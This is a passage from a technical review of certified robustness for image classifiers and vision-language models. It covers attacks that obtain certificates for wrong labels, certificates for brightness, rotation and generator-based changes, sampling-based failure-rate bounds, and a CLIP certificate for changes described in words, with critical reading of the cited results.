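Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on nearly 100% of pictures when any wrong label would do, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. Both attacks succeeded at this less often at higher noise levels. Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, GhostCert's success rate rose from 30% to 100% as the size limit increased, while the Shadow Attack's rose from 30%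 to 65%. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

The near-100% rates appear to include cases where the defence abstains and issues no certificate, because the appendix counts an attack as successful whenever the defence fails to certify the original label. Abstentions were common in the attacks that aimed at a particular label. With one ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, the defence abstained on 84% of GhostCert pictures at a size limit of 2 and on 45% at a limit of 10. The success rates for these targeted attacks are better evidence of false certificates, because they count only pictures certified for the attacker's chosen label. An abstention can harm a system that needs an answer, but it does not mislead anyone about the label.

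GhostCert's certificates for wrong labels had an average radius that approached or exceeded that of the unaltered images when the target was the single ResNet-50. The same was true for the ensemble at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 1 all the attacks produced smaller radii than the unaltered images had. Against DensePure, GhostCert's radii were similar to or slightly smaller than the Shadow Attack's.

In two published examples, the unaltered pictures had certified radii of 0.40 and 0.58. After GhostCert changes of size 4 and 6, both were certified for a wrong label with a radius of 1.23. The Shadow Attack needed changes of about 13 on the same pictures. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each picture, and 1.23 is the largest radius that 1,000 copies can certify at σ = 0.5. At that noise level, all the copies must have received the wrong label.

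The object-shaped regions matter less than the description of the method suggests. In a check on 20 pictures with a limit of 10, the attack succeeded on 90% of pictures with either the chosen regions or a random mask covering half the pixels, when any wrong label counted as success. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, it succeeded on six pictures (30%) with the chosen regions and one (5%) with the random mask.

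The user study is weak evidence that people cannot see the changes. Participants saw pairs of attacked pictures, one from GhostCert and one from the Shadow Attack, and chose the more natural one. They preferred GhostCert's 74% of the time at a limit of 2, and between 58% and 62% of the time at limits of 6 to 10. This shows that GhostCert's pictures look more natural than the Shadow Attack's, which had larger changes, but not that people would fail to notice the change next to the original. Most objects are probably still recognisable after changes of this size, but the study did not confirm this by asking participants to name them, and a changed region might make a dog look slightly more like a fox.

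### Why the theorem still holds

Neither attack contradicts the proof behind the certificates, as both groups acknowledge. Suppose that the original picture $x$ has a certificate of radius $R$ for the correct label, and the attacked picture $x'$ has one of radius $R'$ for a wrong label. The two balls cannot overlap, so the attacker must have moved the picture by at least the sum of the two radii:

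$$\|x'-x\|_2\;\ge\;R+R'$$

In the first GhostCert example, the radii of 0.40 and 1.23 add up to 1.63, less than the attack's change of size 4. The original certificate ruled out a different label within 0.40, a tenth of the size of that change. Only a successful attack within 0.40 would have shown that the stated radius was too large.

The same inequality rules out some attacks. With 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 1, a picture can have a certified radius of up to 2.46. If its radius is above 2, no attack with a size limit of 2 can change its label, whichever region the attacker chooses.

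A guarantee issued for an attacked picture helps the attacker, because it protects the wrong label. In the GhostCert example, no further change smaller than 1.23 can restore the correct label, so a defender cannot undo the attack by adding a little noise or slightly adjusting the colours. The check that Mangal and colleagues recommend for deployed systems would pass this picture at any required radius up to 1.23. Their theorem does not cover this case, because the attacker changed the picture by 4.

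### Certificates as information for an attacker

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that people misunderstand certificates, which measure how far a picture is from a change of class, whether or not its current class is correct. The nearest change might lead from a clean picture to an attacked one, from an attacked picture back to a clean one, or from one wrong class to another. They conclude that certificates cannot distinguish clean pictures from attacked ones, because both can be certified. They call this problem "detection without distinction".

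GhostCert supports this conclusion, because its wrong labels often have radii as large as those of the original labels. The radius may still help detect a particular attack. In the ImageNet tests at σ = 1, Shadow Attack pictures had a smaller average radius than natural ones, so a radius threshold would have removed more attacked pictures than natural ones. On CIFAR10, the same threshold would have removed more natural pictures. An attacker who knows the threshold can aim for a radius that the system accepts.

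Cullen and colleagues also reject the idea that the radius measures how much effort an attack requires, because an attacker can use the certificates to find a smaller change. Cullen, Liu and colleagues had demonstrated this a year earlier in *Et Tu Certifications* (2024), but there they still called the size of the certified ball a reliable proxy for an attacker's effort, so their view seems to have changed.

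The attack uses certificates in two stages. It begins at the original picture and moves towards a point where the two leading labels have equal support. If the current picture has a certified radius $r_i$ for the correct label, no picture within that distance gets a wrong label, so the search skips the whole ball by taking a step slightly longer than $r_i$. This saves the time an ordinary search would spend on pictures inside the ball.

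Once the attack finds a picture with a wrong label, it uses that picture's own certificate to make the change smaller. Every picture within $r_i$ of the current one also has the wrong label, so the search can safely move almost that far back towards the original $x_0$:

$$x_{i+1}=x_i+(1-\kappa)\,r_i\,\frac{x_0-x_i}{\|x_0-x_i\|}$$

The small number κ keeps the new picture inside the ball. For example, if the attack finds a wrongly labelled picture at a distance of 3 from the original, and that picture has a certified radius of 0.8, it can reduce the distance to just over 2.2 without testing anything in between. The attack then certifies the new picture and repeats the step.

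The table compares this attack with PGD, a standard search that does not use certificates, at σ = 0.5. Sizes are medians over successful attacks.

| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Size of change | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, with certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 0.5 seconds |
| CIFAR10, PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.2 seconds |
| ImageNet, with certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 4.5 seconds |
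| ImageNet, PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.5 seconds |

On CIFAR10, the attack's change was about 10% smaller. This comparison is fairer than the one on ImageNet because the success rates are almost equal. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on fewer pictures, which may have been the easier ones, so its real advantage is probably smaller than the difference in medians. The attack was much faster on both datasets.

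These results also show that a certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of class. The changes the attack found were typically 56% larger than the certified radius on CIFAR10 and 127% larger on ImageNet. The distance to the nearest picture with a different label lies between the certified radius and the size of the change the attack found. As with the other attacks, no certificate was false.

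Cullen and colleagues advise operators to keep certificates secret. Operators would also have to hide the vote shares, because anyone who knows these and σ can calculate the radius. The attack still outperformed the others when it had only an estimate of σ. Secrecy does little against an attacker with a copy of the model, who can run the certification procedure privately. It may hinder an outsider, but it also prevents users from seeing the certificate that is supposed to reassure them. An operator could still use certificates internally to decide which answers to withhold, though this would reveal to an attacker whether each picture had passed.

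### When something limits the size of the change

Mangal and colleagues' theorem about deployed systems is a good reply to the complaint that certificates cannot identify attacked pictures. As Zargarbashi and colleagues note, when no attacker can exceed the certified radius, the operator can trust the prediction without knowing whether the picture is clean or an attack on it has failed. The original label may still be wrong, but the attacker did not cause that error.

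Some disturbances do have a known limit. For example, rounding every colour value to one of 256 levels changes each value by at most 0.002, so it cannot move a 224 × 224 pixel picture by more than 0.76 in ℓ2 distance. A certificate with a radius of 0.8 therefore proves that this rounding did not change the label. Brau and colleagues point out that the mathematics of robustness does not require a deliberate attacker, and a certificate is easiest to interpret when the disturbance comes from equipment with a specified maximum error.

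A website that accepts pictures from strangers never sees the originals, so it cannot measure how much anyone has changed them. Ghiasi et al. and GhostCert both show that a change well outside the certified ball can be hard to notice, so an attacker has little reason to stay inside it. A certificate still rules out the smallest changes, but it cannot justify telling users that a certified picture is free of manipulation.

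The remaining dispute is over how much this partial protection matters. None of these attacks shows that the minimum requirement proposed by Mangal and colleagues is unnecessary. Cullen and colleagues object mainly to how people understand the guarantee, and add that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. These positions are compatible if operators state the limit and explain that the guarantee is that the output stays constant. Whether the protection is worth the computation depends on how often real attackers use changes small enough for a certificate to cover, which neither side has measured.

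### Certified mistakes about garments and dishes

The ImageNet figures show that a wrong answer can receive a certificate without an attack. A VLM that misidentifies an unaltered garment could therefore have a certificate for its mistake, though this is an inference, since none of the cultural tests included certificate calculations. Suppose a model's output for the country of origin of a Nepali garment is "India". If 99% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.5 also produce "India" and the other 1% produce "Nepal", the certified radius is 1.16. The radius would be the same if the model gave the correct answer equally often.

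CultureMix provides some evidence that such stable mistakes are common. On plain pictures of dishes, its ten models named the right country 26.1% of the time on average, but the average entropy of their answers was only 0.20. The entropy for a dish is at least 0.56 if its four plain pictures do not all get the same answer, so on average the models must have named the same country on all four for at least 64% of the dishes. If the accuracy figure covers the same pictures, they were right on all four for at most 26.1% of the dishes, and so were consistently wrong about more than a third. None of these pictures had the heavy noise used in smoothing, so this does not establish what radii the errors would have.

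Heavy noise could favour some wrong answers. A model may need to see fine embroidery to identify a garment's country correctly, and noise hides that detail. If the model defaults to the same country, such as India or China, whenever a garment is unclear, its votes would be nearly unanimous and the wrong answer would receive a large certified radius. This is speculation, but it resembles the case of the four birds on a wire.

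A foreign flag could also produce a certified error without any search, because its broad areas of colour should remain recognisable under moderate noise. If a model answers "Brazil" for nearly every noisy copy of the adobo picture with the Brazilian flag, the smoothed model has a certificate for "Brazil" around that picture. It may also have one for "Philippines" around the original. Both certificates would be valid, because the pictures are about 39 apart in ℓ2 distance.

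Certificates that take less computation may introduce another kind of error on rare items. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the 1,950 noisy copies usually needed for certification with a single copy and a threshold set in advance on a sample of ordinary pictures. They guarantee that, on average over many future pictures, at most 5% should pass the check even though an attack has changed their label. They warn that the rate can be higher in uncommon classes. The check could therefore fail more often on a garment that seldom appears in the sample, which the model is also more likely to misidentify in the first place.

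Researchers could test the main inference without making new pictures. They would run smoothing on the plain photographs in ConfusedTourist, group the replies by country, and compare the share of photographs that receive a certificate with the share that receive one for the correct country.

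## Certificates for rotations, brightness and other named changes

Some simple changes to a picture are very large in pixel distance. Brightening a 224 × 224 colour picture by 0.2 adds the same amount to all 150,528 values, so its ℓ2 size is 0.2 × √150,528, or about 78, twice that of the pasted flag. To certify a radius of 78 with 100,000 noisy copies, pixel smoothing would need a σ of about 20, which is twenty times the difference between black and white. But a single number, 0.2, describes the whole change, and *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adds the random noise to that number instead of to the pixels.

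### Smoothing over brightness

Their smoothed classifier takes a vote as before, but each copy differs from the original only by a random brightness shift, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that σ is 0.3 and 90% of the copies get the top label. The radius formula is the same as for pixel noise:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)=0.3\times 1.28\approx 0.38$$

This time $R$ is a brightness shift. No shift of less than 0.38 in either direction can change the answer, so the certificate covers the shift of 0.2. The brightened or darkened pictures it covers can be almost 150 away from the original in pixel distance.

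A brightness certificate can extend to such large changes because it covers so few images, all on the single line formed by adding a constant to every pixel of the original. It does not cover a brightened photograph with a flag in the corner, or even one with a single altered pixel.

The proof relies on a property of brightness. Adding 0.2 and then a random shift gives the same picture as adding their sum once, so brightening the input only moves the bell curve of random shifts along by 0.2. Li and colleagues call a change resolvable if making it twice is always the same as making it once with another setting:

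$$\phi(\phi(x,\alpha),\beta)=\phi(x,\gamma_\alpha(\beta))$$

Here $\phi(x,\alpha)$ is the image $x$ changed with setting $\alpha$, and $\gamma_\alpha$ is a smooth, one-to-one function of $\beta$. For brightness, $\gamma_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha+\beta$. For Gaussian blur, the squared radii add, so a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5. Shifting an image sideways is resolvable if the program fills the empty edge with a reflection of the image, but not if it fills the edge with black, because shifting the image back then leaves a black strip.

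The rule also fails for brightness in ordinary image files, because pixel values are clipped at 1. Brightening a value of 0.9 by 0.2 gives 1.0, and darkening the result by 0.2 gives 0.8 instead of the original 0.9. Li and colleagues certify brightness changes without this clipping. The difference matters more as the radius grows. If all 100,000 copies agreed at σ = 0.3, the certificate would cover shifts of up to 1.14, but a saved picture brightened by 1 is completely white.

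### Why rotation needs an extra bound

Rotating a picture moves most pixels to positions between grid points, so the program has to blend neighbouring values, which is called interpolation. A picture rotated twice by 15 degrees is interpolated twice, so it differs slightly from one rotated once by 30 degrees. Rotation is therefore not resolvable, and adding noise only to the angle does not give an exact guarantee.

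Li and colleagues go back to pixel noise for such changes. They rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$ and compute an ordinary ℓ2 radius around each rotated picture. If the label is the same at all of these angles, it is also the same at every angle in the range $S$, provided that

$$\max_{\alpha\in S}\;\min_i\;\|\phi(x,\alpha)-\phi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2<R,$$

where $R$ is the smallest of the radii. The left side is the interpolation error, the greatest distance from any rotated picture to the nearest sampled one. When it is below $R$, every rotated picture lies inside at least one certified ball.

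Computing that maximum exactly would require testing infinitely many angles. Li and colleagues instead test more angles between each pair of neighbouring angles and add a safety margin based on how fast the picture can change as it turns. This calculation involves only the picture, so they can reuse it for any classifier. They also black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, because otherwise the corners would move in and out of view.

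Returning to pixel noise lowers accuracy. At σ = 0.25, the classifier labelled 55.6% of unrotated ImageNet pictures correctly but could certify only 9.8% against rotations of up to 30 degrees. At σ = 0.5 these figures were 46.2% and 30.4%, and at σ = 1 they were 32.2% and 20.0%. The balls are too small to cover the gaps between angles when there is too little noise, and the classifier can no longer recognise the objects when there is too much.

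### Results on ImageNet

The table gives the main results from *TSS*, measured on 500 pictures. The third column shows the share of pictures with a correct and certified label. The last column shows the accuracy of an undefended classifier under the strongest attack the researchers tried within the same range. That classifier scored 74.4% without an attack.

| Change | Range | Certified and correct | Undefended, under attack |
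|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

These were the first substantial certificates for such changes on full-size ImageNet pictures. The best earlier result for rotation was 16%, and it held only for angles drawn at random. The brightness guarantee reduced accuracy very little, since the smoothed classifier scored 72.2% on unaltered pictures. The loss was larger for rotation and scaling. Under the same scaling attacks, the smoothed classifier scored 36.4%, well below the undefended classifier, so a user concerned only with known attacks would have done better without the certificate.

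The ranges also assume that an attacker makes only the named change. Li and colleagues relaxed this assumption by allowing a further pixel change of ℓ2 size up to 0.05 on top of rotation and brightness, and still certified 26.6% of the pictures. That allowance is very small, since rounding the colour values to 256 levels typically changes a picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.44.

Certification against one set of changes helped only slightly against others. Li and colleagues tested a model trained for blur, brightness, contrast and translation on ImageNet-C, a set of images with about 20 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and frost. At the highest severity it scored 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for an undefended model and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method that offers no certificate.

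### Combined changes and changes without a formula

Photographs often vary in several ways at once. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) extended smoothing to any combination of resolvable changes. The method estimates how quickly the top label's share of votes can fall as the settings move away from the unaltered picture, and adds up the possible losses along the path. If the share cannot drop to one half before the path ends, the label stays the same along it. For brightness alone, this gives the same radius as before.

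On ImageNet, the method certified 46% of images against brightness shifts of up to 0.2 combined with translations of up to 56 pixels, compared with 2% for *TSS*. The share fell to 6% when contrast, brightness and translation were combined, even though the ranges were fairly small. With so many sources of noise, the correct label often received less than half of the votes.

This guarantee holds only if every change is resolvable, which excludes rotation, and the estimated rates are accurate. Korzh and colleagues estimate the rates from random samples and interpolate between grid points. They find that the estimates stabilize as the number of samples grows, but a slight underestimate could still make the certificate slightly too large.

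Other changes have no convenient formula at all. Zoom blur, the streaking that appears when a lens zooms during an exposure, is one example. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate such a change and certify the imitation. The network encodes the picture and the setting separately, adds the two codes and turns the sum into a changed picture. During smoothing, the method adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ to the setting and further noise with standard deviation $\sigma_2$ inside the network. The radius is

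$$R=\frac{1}{2M}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),\qquad M=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{D^2}{\sigma_2^2}},$$

where $D$ measures how far the imitated change is from being resolvable. If $D$ is zero, this is the familiar formula. If $D$ is 1 and the two noise levels are equal, the radius is 29% smaller.

A user wants a guarantee for the real blur. Hao and colleagues prove that if the imitation is always within ε of the real change, the true radius is at least $R(1-A\varepsilon)$, where $A$ is a constant that depends on the imitating network. The weak point is this condition, because developers can measure the error on sample pictures and settings, but those measurements do not prove a limit for all the others.

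On CIFAR10, the method certified 44.6% of pictures against zoom blur, 45.3% against pixelation and 25.0% against defocus blur, three changes that the earlier methods could not handle. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, it certified 65.6%, slightly less than the 70.6% for *TSS*, which has a bound designed for rotation. The experiments used only small pictures, from MNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100.

### Moving through a generator's latent space

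A generative model can produce changes that nobody could write down as a formula, such as turning a person's head or opening their eyes. It converts a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Moving gradually from one code to another usually changes the picture gradually, so a straight line between two codes can represent a family of pictures.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, used a system called ApproxLine to certify classifiers along lines between two codes in a generative model. In one example, they encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image. Points on the line between the two codes decoded to views of the head at intermediate angles, and the system checked whether a baldness classifier gave the same answer for all of them.

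ApproxLine follows the line through the generator and the classifier one layer at a time. In the networks tested, each layer bends a straight line at certain points, so the line becomes a chain of shorter segments. When there are too many segments to track, ApproxLine replaces groups of them with boxes that contain them. If all the final segments and boxes have the same label, this proves that every point on the line gets that label. ApproxLine can also prove bounds on the share of the line that gets a particular label, without random sampling.

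The proof covers the pictures that the generator makes, but it doesn't show that they are really the same head at different angles. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, point out that a person's apparent gender may change along the path between two views of a face. A path from a picture to a version rotated by 30 degrees may even pass through one rotated by 90 degrees.

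Their own system, GCERT, retrains the generator to try to prevent this. The retraining is meant to provide continuity, meaning that small steps in the code produce small changes in the picture, and independence, meaning that each direction changes only one feature. To find such directions, GCERT analyses how each part of the picture responds to small changes in the code. It found about 35 directions for one set of face photographs. It then certifies a classifier along a line in the chosen direction, using the same kind of segment tracking.

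Yuan and colleagues assume in their proof that both properties hold perfectly, so that the line contains all the intended pictures and no others. The retraining uses a penalty to encourage continuity, but this does not ensure continuity everywhere. They checked 10,000 random points for each of several geometric changes, such as rotation and scaling, and every point passed. For opened eyes or a change of weather, they had no correct pictures to compare with, so they relied mainly on looking at examples. The certificate also starts from the generator's reconstruction of a photograph, which may not match the photograph exactly.

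GCERT cannot certify a change that is missing from its generator's training data. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a generator trained only on images of closed eyes, which leaves an attacker free to use open eyes. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) notes that this need for examples of every variation limits the practical use of such methods.

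A generator trained on food photographs might learn a direction that adds a Brazilian flag. Brazilian flags on the web mostly appear beside Brazilian food, so the same direction would probably also make the dish look more Brazilian. In that case, a model that changed its answer to "Brazil" after the edit might be correct.

### What "any misleading cultural cue" would require

All these certificates begin with a precise description of the allowed changes. For flags, the simplest description is a list: 195 national flags in four corners and three sizes give 2,340 altered versions of a photograph. A tester can run the model on every version, and if the answer never changes, that is a complete proof for this list. This method requires no theory or access to the model's internals, and takes about a fortieth of the 100,000 runs that a typical smoothing certificate requires.

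Exhaustive checks of this kind already exist for simpler changes. VeriVis, for example, tries every possible translation of a picture. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, it certified 43.2% of ImageNet pictures against shifts of up to 100 pixels, while their smoothing method certified 50.0%.

The list soon becomes too long. A flag 45 pixels square has 32,400 possible positions in a 224 × 224 picture, so the 195 flags give 6.3 million pictures for that size alone. The methods for brightness and rotation do not shorten the list. Pasting a flag in one place and then another leaves two flags, so the change is not resolvable. If a plain flag differs from its surroundings by 0.5 per value, moving it sideways by a single pixel changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 8. The balls around neighbouring positions have a radius of at most 3.8 at σ = 1, which is too small to cover that step.

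Adding a second flag also does not undo the first. A brightness certificate for an incoming picture protects against an earlier brightness change, because another brightness change can recover the original. But if an attacker has already added a flag, the original is not on the tester's list. The list can therefore certify clean photographs in a laboratory, but it cannot protect a website that receives altered ones.

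Certified defences against adversarial patches instead limit the area of the change and allow any content inside it. Suppose a system labels a picture 224 times, each time using only a vertical strip 20 pixels wide, and picks the label with the most votes. A flag 45 pixels wide can touch at most 64 of these strips. If the winning label leads by more than 128 votes, nothing inside the flag's area can change the result, and this also holds if the flag was there from the start. The drawback is that the model must recognise the dish from narrow strips. The guarantee also applies to patches that change the correct answer, such as one that covers the dish with another dish. It does not cover a new background.

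"Any misleading cultural cue" could include a landmark, a football shirt, a word on a menu or a style of wall tile, as well as a flag in a rectangle. These cues have no common settings to which noise could be added, and nobody can list them all. A definition would also need a test to reject any edit that alters the dish itself. No program can reliably perform that test, for much the same reason that nobody has a distance measure that matches meaning.

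In practice, people check the edits. *DreamRealm* (2026) describes building a large set of edited pictures for testing VLMs. Of 56,518 candidates for counting questions, 53,900 led to an edited image, 24,752 passed an intermediate check and 14,552 ended as pairs that people approved. The yield of about 26% covers the whole process, so it does not measure how often human reviewers rejected a picture. *EviSafe* (2026), a safety test that uses edited images, notes that such edits need separate checks that the intended change worked, the rest of the picture stayed the same, and the image quality is acceptable. It found edits of whole scenes less reliable than edits of text or single objects.

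### Failure rates instead of guarantees

If nobody can list the allowed changes, a tester can still sample them. Suppose that a tester makes 300 random edits and the model's answer survives all of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01.$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. If three of the 300 edits had caused failures, the limit would be about 2.6%. This method works for any model and any kind of edit, including edits made by an image generator, as long as someone checks that the correct answer stayed the same.

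The result applies only to edits drawn in the same way. Suppose the tester chooses flags at random from all 195, and exactly one, perhaps a neighbouring country's, always misleads the model. The failure rate is then 0.5%, and there is a 21% chance that 300 draws never include that flag. Checking all 195 would take fewer runs and certainly find it. For the stronger models in ConfusedTourist, the nearest country's flag did far more damage than the farthest country's, so choosing flags at random would make these models look safer than they are.

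A low failure rate offers little protection against an adversary. If 1% of edits fool the model, an attacker who can test edits on it needs about 100 attempts on average to find one that works. Qraitem and colleagues searched roughly 87,000 marks from the web. If 1% of such a pool worked, an attacker would have about 870 to choose from.

Proving much lower failure rates by counting takes many more runs. A limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 edits without a failure. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, tried to reduce this number by measuring how close each edit came to changing the answer. Let $Z$ be the largest change in any class probability after a random edit, and let $d$ be half the gap between the top two classes on the unaltered picture. If $Z$ is smaller than $d$, the label cannot change. For any positive $t$, a standard inequality then limits the failure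 rate:

$$P(Z\ge d)\le\frac{\mathbb E\big[e^{tZ}\big]}{e^{td}}$$

If the probabilities barely move in any of the samples, the right side can be extremely small. The researchers estimate the average from 200 random edits, repeat this 30 times, keep the largest result and increase it slightly for safety. With these 6,000 edits, they report upper limits on the failure rate below one in ten billion for many pictures. On CIFAR10, 64.6% of pictures had a correct label and a limit that low for random rotations of up to 10 degrees.

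Such small numbers depend on an assumption about how $Z$ is distributed. No sample of 6,000 can rule out a rare edit that affects the model very differently from the rest. The researchers also tested each picture on a fixed grid of settings. In two of their 36 experiments, both combining scaling and brightness, more pictures received the limit of one in ten billion than passed at every setting on the grid. If both figures cover the same 500 pictures, then in each of these experiments at least one picture that the method had rated almost perfectly safe failed on the grid. The method also needs the model's class probabilities, which a commercial VLM may not reveal. Pautov and colleagues leave the worst case to future work.

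*Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) shows that the choice of edits also determines which errors a test can find in VLMs that read values from charts. Suppose a model reads every value 10% too high. If a tester doubles all the values in the chart, the model's readings also double, so the test misses the error. If the tester instead adds 10 to every value, the readings rise by 11, which exposes it. A model that always reads 5 too high passes when the tester adds 10 but fails when the tester doubles the values. In tests on three models, these numerical edits exposed significantly more errors than swapping labels or zooming in, so a model could pass thousands of random zooms and still misread every chart.

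## A certificate for changes described in words

Gyoza, Japanese dumplings, are usually shaped like a half-moon, and no change in brightness, rotation or blur will turn a photograph of them into one of triangular gyoza. Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) let the user describe the change with two texts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". They then certify CLIP's label along a path from the photograph's embedding towards the second description. Unlike certificates based on image generators, their method requires no training pictures of the change. A user could also type "a photo of adobo with a Brazilian flag", so the method can at least express the kind of change that misled the models in ConfusedTourist.

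### A path between two descriptions

CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so all images and texts are points on a sphere, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product. Let $z$ be the embedding of the photograph, $u_a$ that of "a photo of gyoza" and $u_{a'}$ that of "a photo of triangular gyoza". The two text embeddings span a plane through the centre of the sphere. Yang and colleagues assume that the cosine similarity between a picture and a description measures how strongly the picture has the described quality. On this assumption, a change that affects only how well the picture matches the two texts affects only the part of $z$ in their plane.

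The method therefore splits $z$ into its projection onto the plane, which has length $r$, and a remainder $z_\perp$ at right angles to the plane. It rotates the projection and keeps the remainder fixed:

$$\gamma(\varphi)=r\,(\cos\varphi\; e_1+\sin\varphi\; e_2)+z_\perp$$

Here $e_1$ points towards $u_a$, and $e_2$ is perpendicular to $e_1$ within the plane, on the side of $u_{a'}$. Every point $\gamma(\varphi)$ has length 1, so CLIP can compare it with the label texts like any other embedding.

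The path starts at the original photograph's angle. In the text-specified version, it ends at the angle of the target text. In the image-specified version, the user supplies a second photograph, of triangular gyoza, and the path ends at the angle of that photograph's projection.

The text-specified end point is somewhat arbitrary. CLIP's training compares images with texts, and *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that this does not constrain how similar two texts are. The angle between "gyoza" and "triangular gyoza" is therefore not a calibrated measure of how triangular a dumpling is.

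### Where the label can change

The label can change only where two labels tie, meaning that their texts are equally similar to the picture. Along the path, the lead of label $c$ over label $c'$ is

$$m(\varphi)=A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C,$$

with $A=r\,e_1\!\cdot(u_c-u_{c'})$, $B=r\,e_2\!\cdot(u_c-u_{c'})$ and $C=z_\perp\!\cdot(u_c-u_{c'})$. The rotation produces the first two terms, and the fixed part of the embedding contributes the constant.

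For example, if a photograph starts at 0 degrees, with $A=0.03$, $B=-0.04$ and $C=0.01$ for "gyoza" against "samosa", then "gyoza" initially leads by 0.04. The sine and cosine terms combine into a single wave of height $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$, so the lead is $0.05\cos(\varphi+53.1^\circ)+0.01$. The lead reaches zero when the cosine is −0.2, at about 48.4 degrees. If the path ends at 60 degrees and no third label takes the lead, the certificate guarantees "gyoza" for about the first 81% of the path and "samosa" for the rest.

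The 101 dish labels form 5,050 pairs, and the labels in each pair tie at no more than two angles in a full circle, unless they tie everywhere. The method computes and sorts all these angles. No pair can tie between two neighbouring angles, so the label is constant there. The result is exact and requires CLIP to process the photograph only once, whereas smoothing typically needs 100,000 noisy copies.

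In the published example, a photograph of gyoza keeps its label for 77% of the path towards "triangular gyoza", then is labelled "samosa". On the path towards "a soft photo of gyoza", the label changes to "dumplings" at 63%, and on the path towards "gyoza on a plate" it never changes. A samosa described as round is labelled "gyoza". Such changes are plausible, as Yang and colleagues say, but a triangular gyoza is still a gyoza, so "samosa" is an error if the description is meant to preserve the answer. "Dumplings" is a less specific name for the same food.

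### Comparison with a blend of two pictures

Yang and colleagues compared their method with ExactLine, which was developed to certify a network along a straight line between two inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) introduced it in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. It works for networks made of simple units such as ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Like ApproxLine, which builds on it, ExactLine splits the line into segments layer by layer. It never replaces segments with boxes, as ApproxLine can, so it locates every change of label exactly. On a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a "weak left" region. A test at sample points had missed this stretch.

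A straight line between two photographs is a cross-fade. The midpoint shows both pictures overlaid, which looks nothing like a slightly triangular dumpling. ExactLine is therefore a weak baseline for changes of shape or viewpoint. Yang and colleagues also do not explain how they applied it to CLIP's vision transformer, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear.

They tested the methods on sequences of pictures in which one quality changes gradually. Multimodal models generated some of the sequences, using three classes each from sets of pet, flower and food pictures, and they discarded those with obvious faults. They assembled others from real photographs in eight datasets. For each sequence, they fitted a smooth arc to the pictures' embeddings and measured the share of this reference path on which the label stays the same as at the start. The score is the average absolute difference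 between that share and the share on the certified path, so lower is better.

| Pictures and change | ExactLine | Text-specified | Image-specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated flowers, shape | 19.3% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Generated food, viewpoint | 14.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Generated food, unusual colours | 9.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Real cars, viewpoint | 31.7% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Real aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
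| Real aircraft, background | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |
| Real Caltech101 objects, style | 10.5% | 11.9% | 7.8% |
| Real flowers, viewpoint | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The text-specified version did worse than ExactLine in three of the 34 comparisons, all in the table, and by less than 2 points each time. The image-specified version never did worse, but it uses the last picture of the sequence to set its end point. The paper's claim that its method consistently outperforms ExactLine on real photographs is too strong for the version that needs only text.

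A method can score zero because the label never changed. All three methods scored zero on the real flowers, most likely because no change of viewpoint altered the label on any path. A rule that always predicted "no change" would also score zero there. The text-specified version scored zero in at least seven of the 24 comparisons on real photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are little evidence of whether the method finds the right place for a change, although they do show that it does not predict a change where there is none.

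The "no change" rule would also have been a useful baseline for the other rows. On the cars, the text-specified score is far better than ExactLine's, but some of that advantage may arise because cross-fades cause CLIP to change labels where real photographs would not. Without the baseline, the size of this effect is unknown. The score also doesn't account for which label comes next, so a path that switches from "gyoza" to "pizza" where the reference switches to "samosa" gets a perfect zero.

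The real sequences are not fully independent of the method either. Yang and colleagues grouped the photographs by their CLIP embeddings, ranked the groups by similarity to the prompts, and then picked pictures by hand. If CLIP encodes a description wrongly, the reference path may contain some of the same error.

### How far apart matching images and texts are

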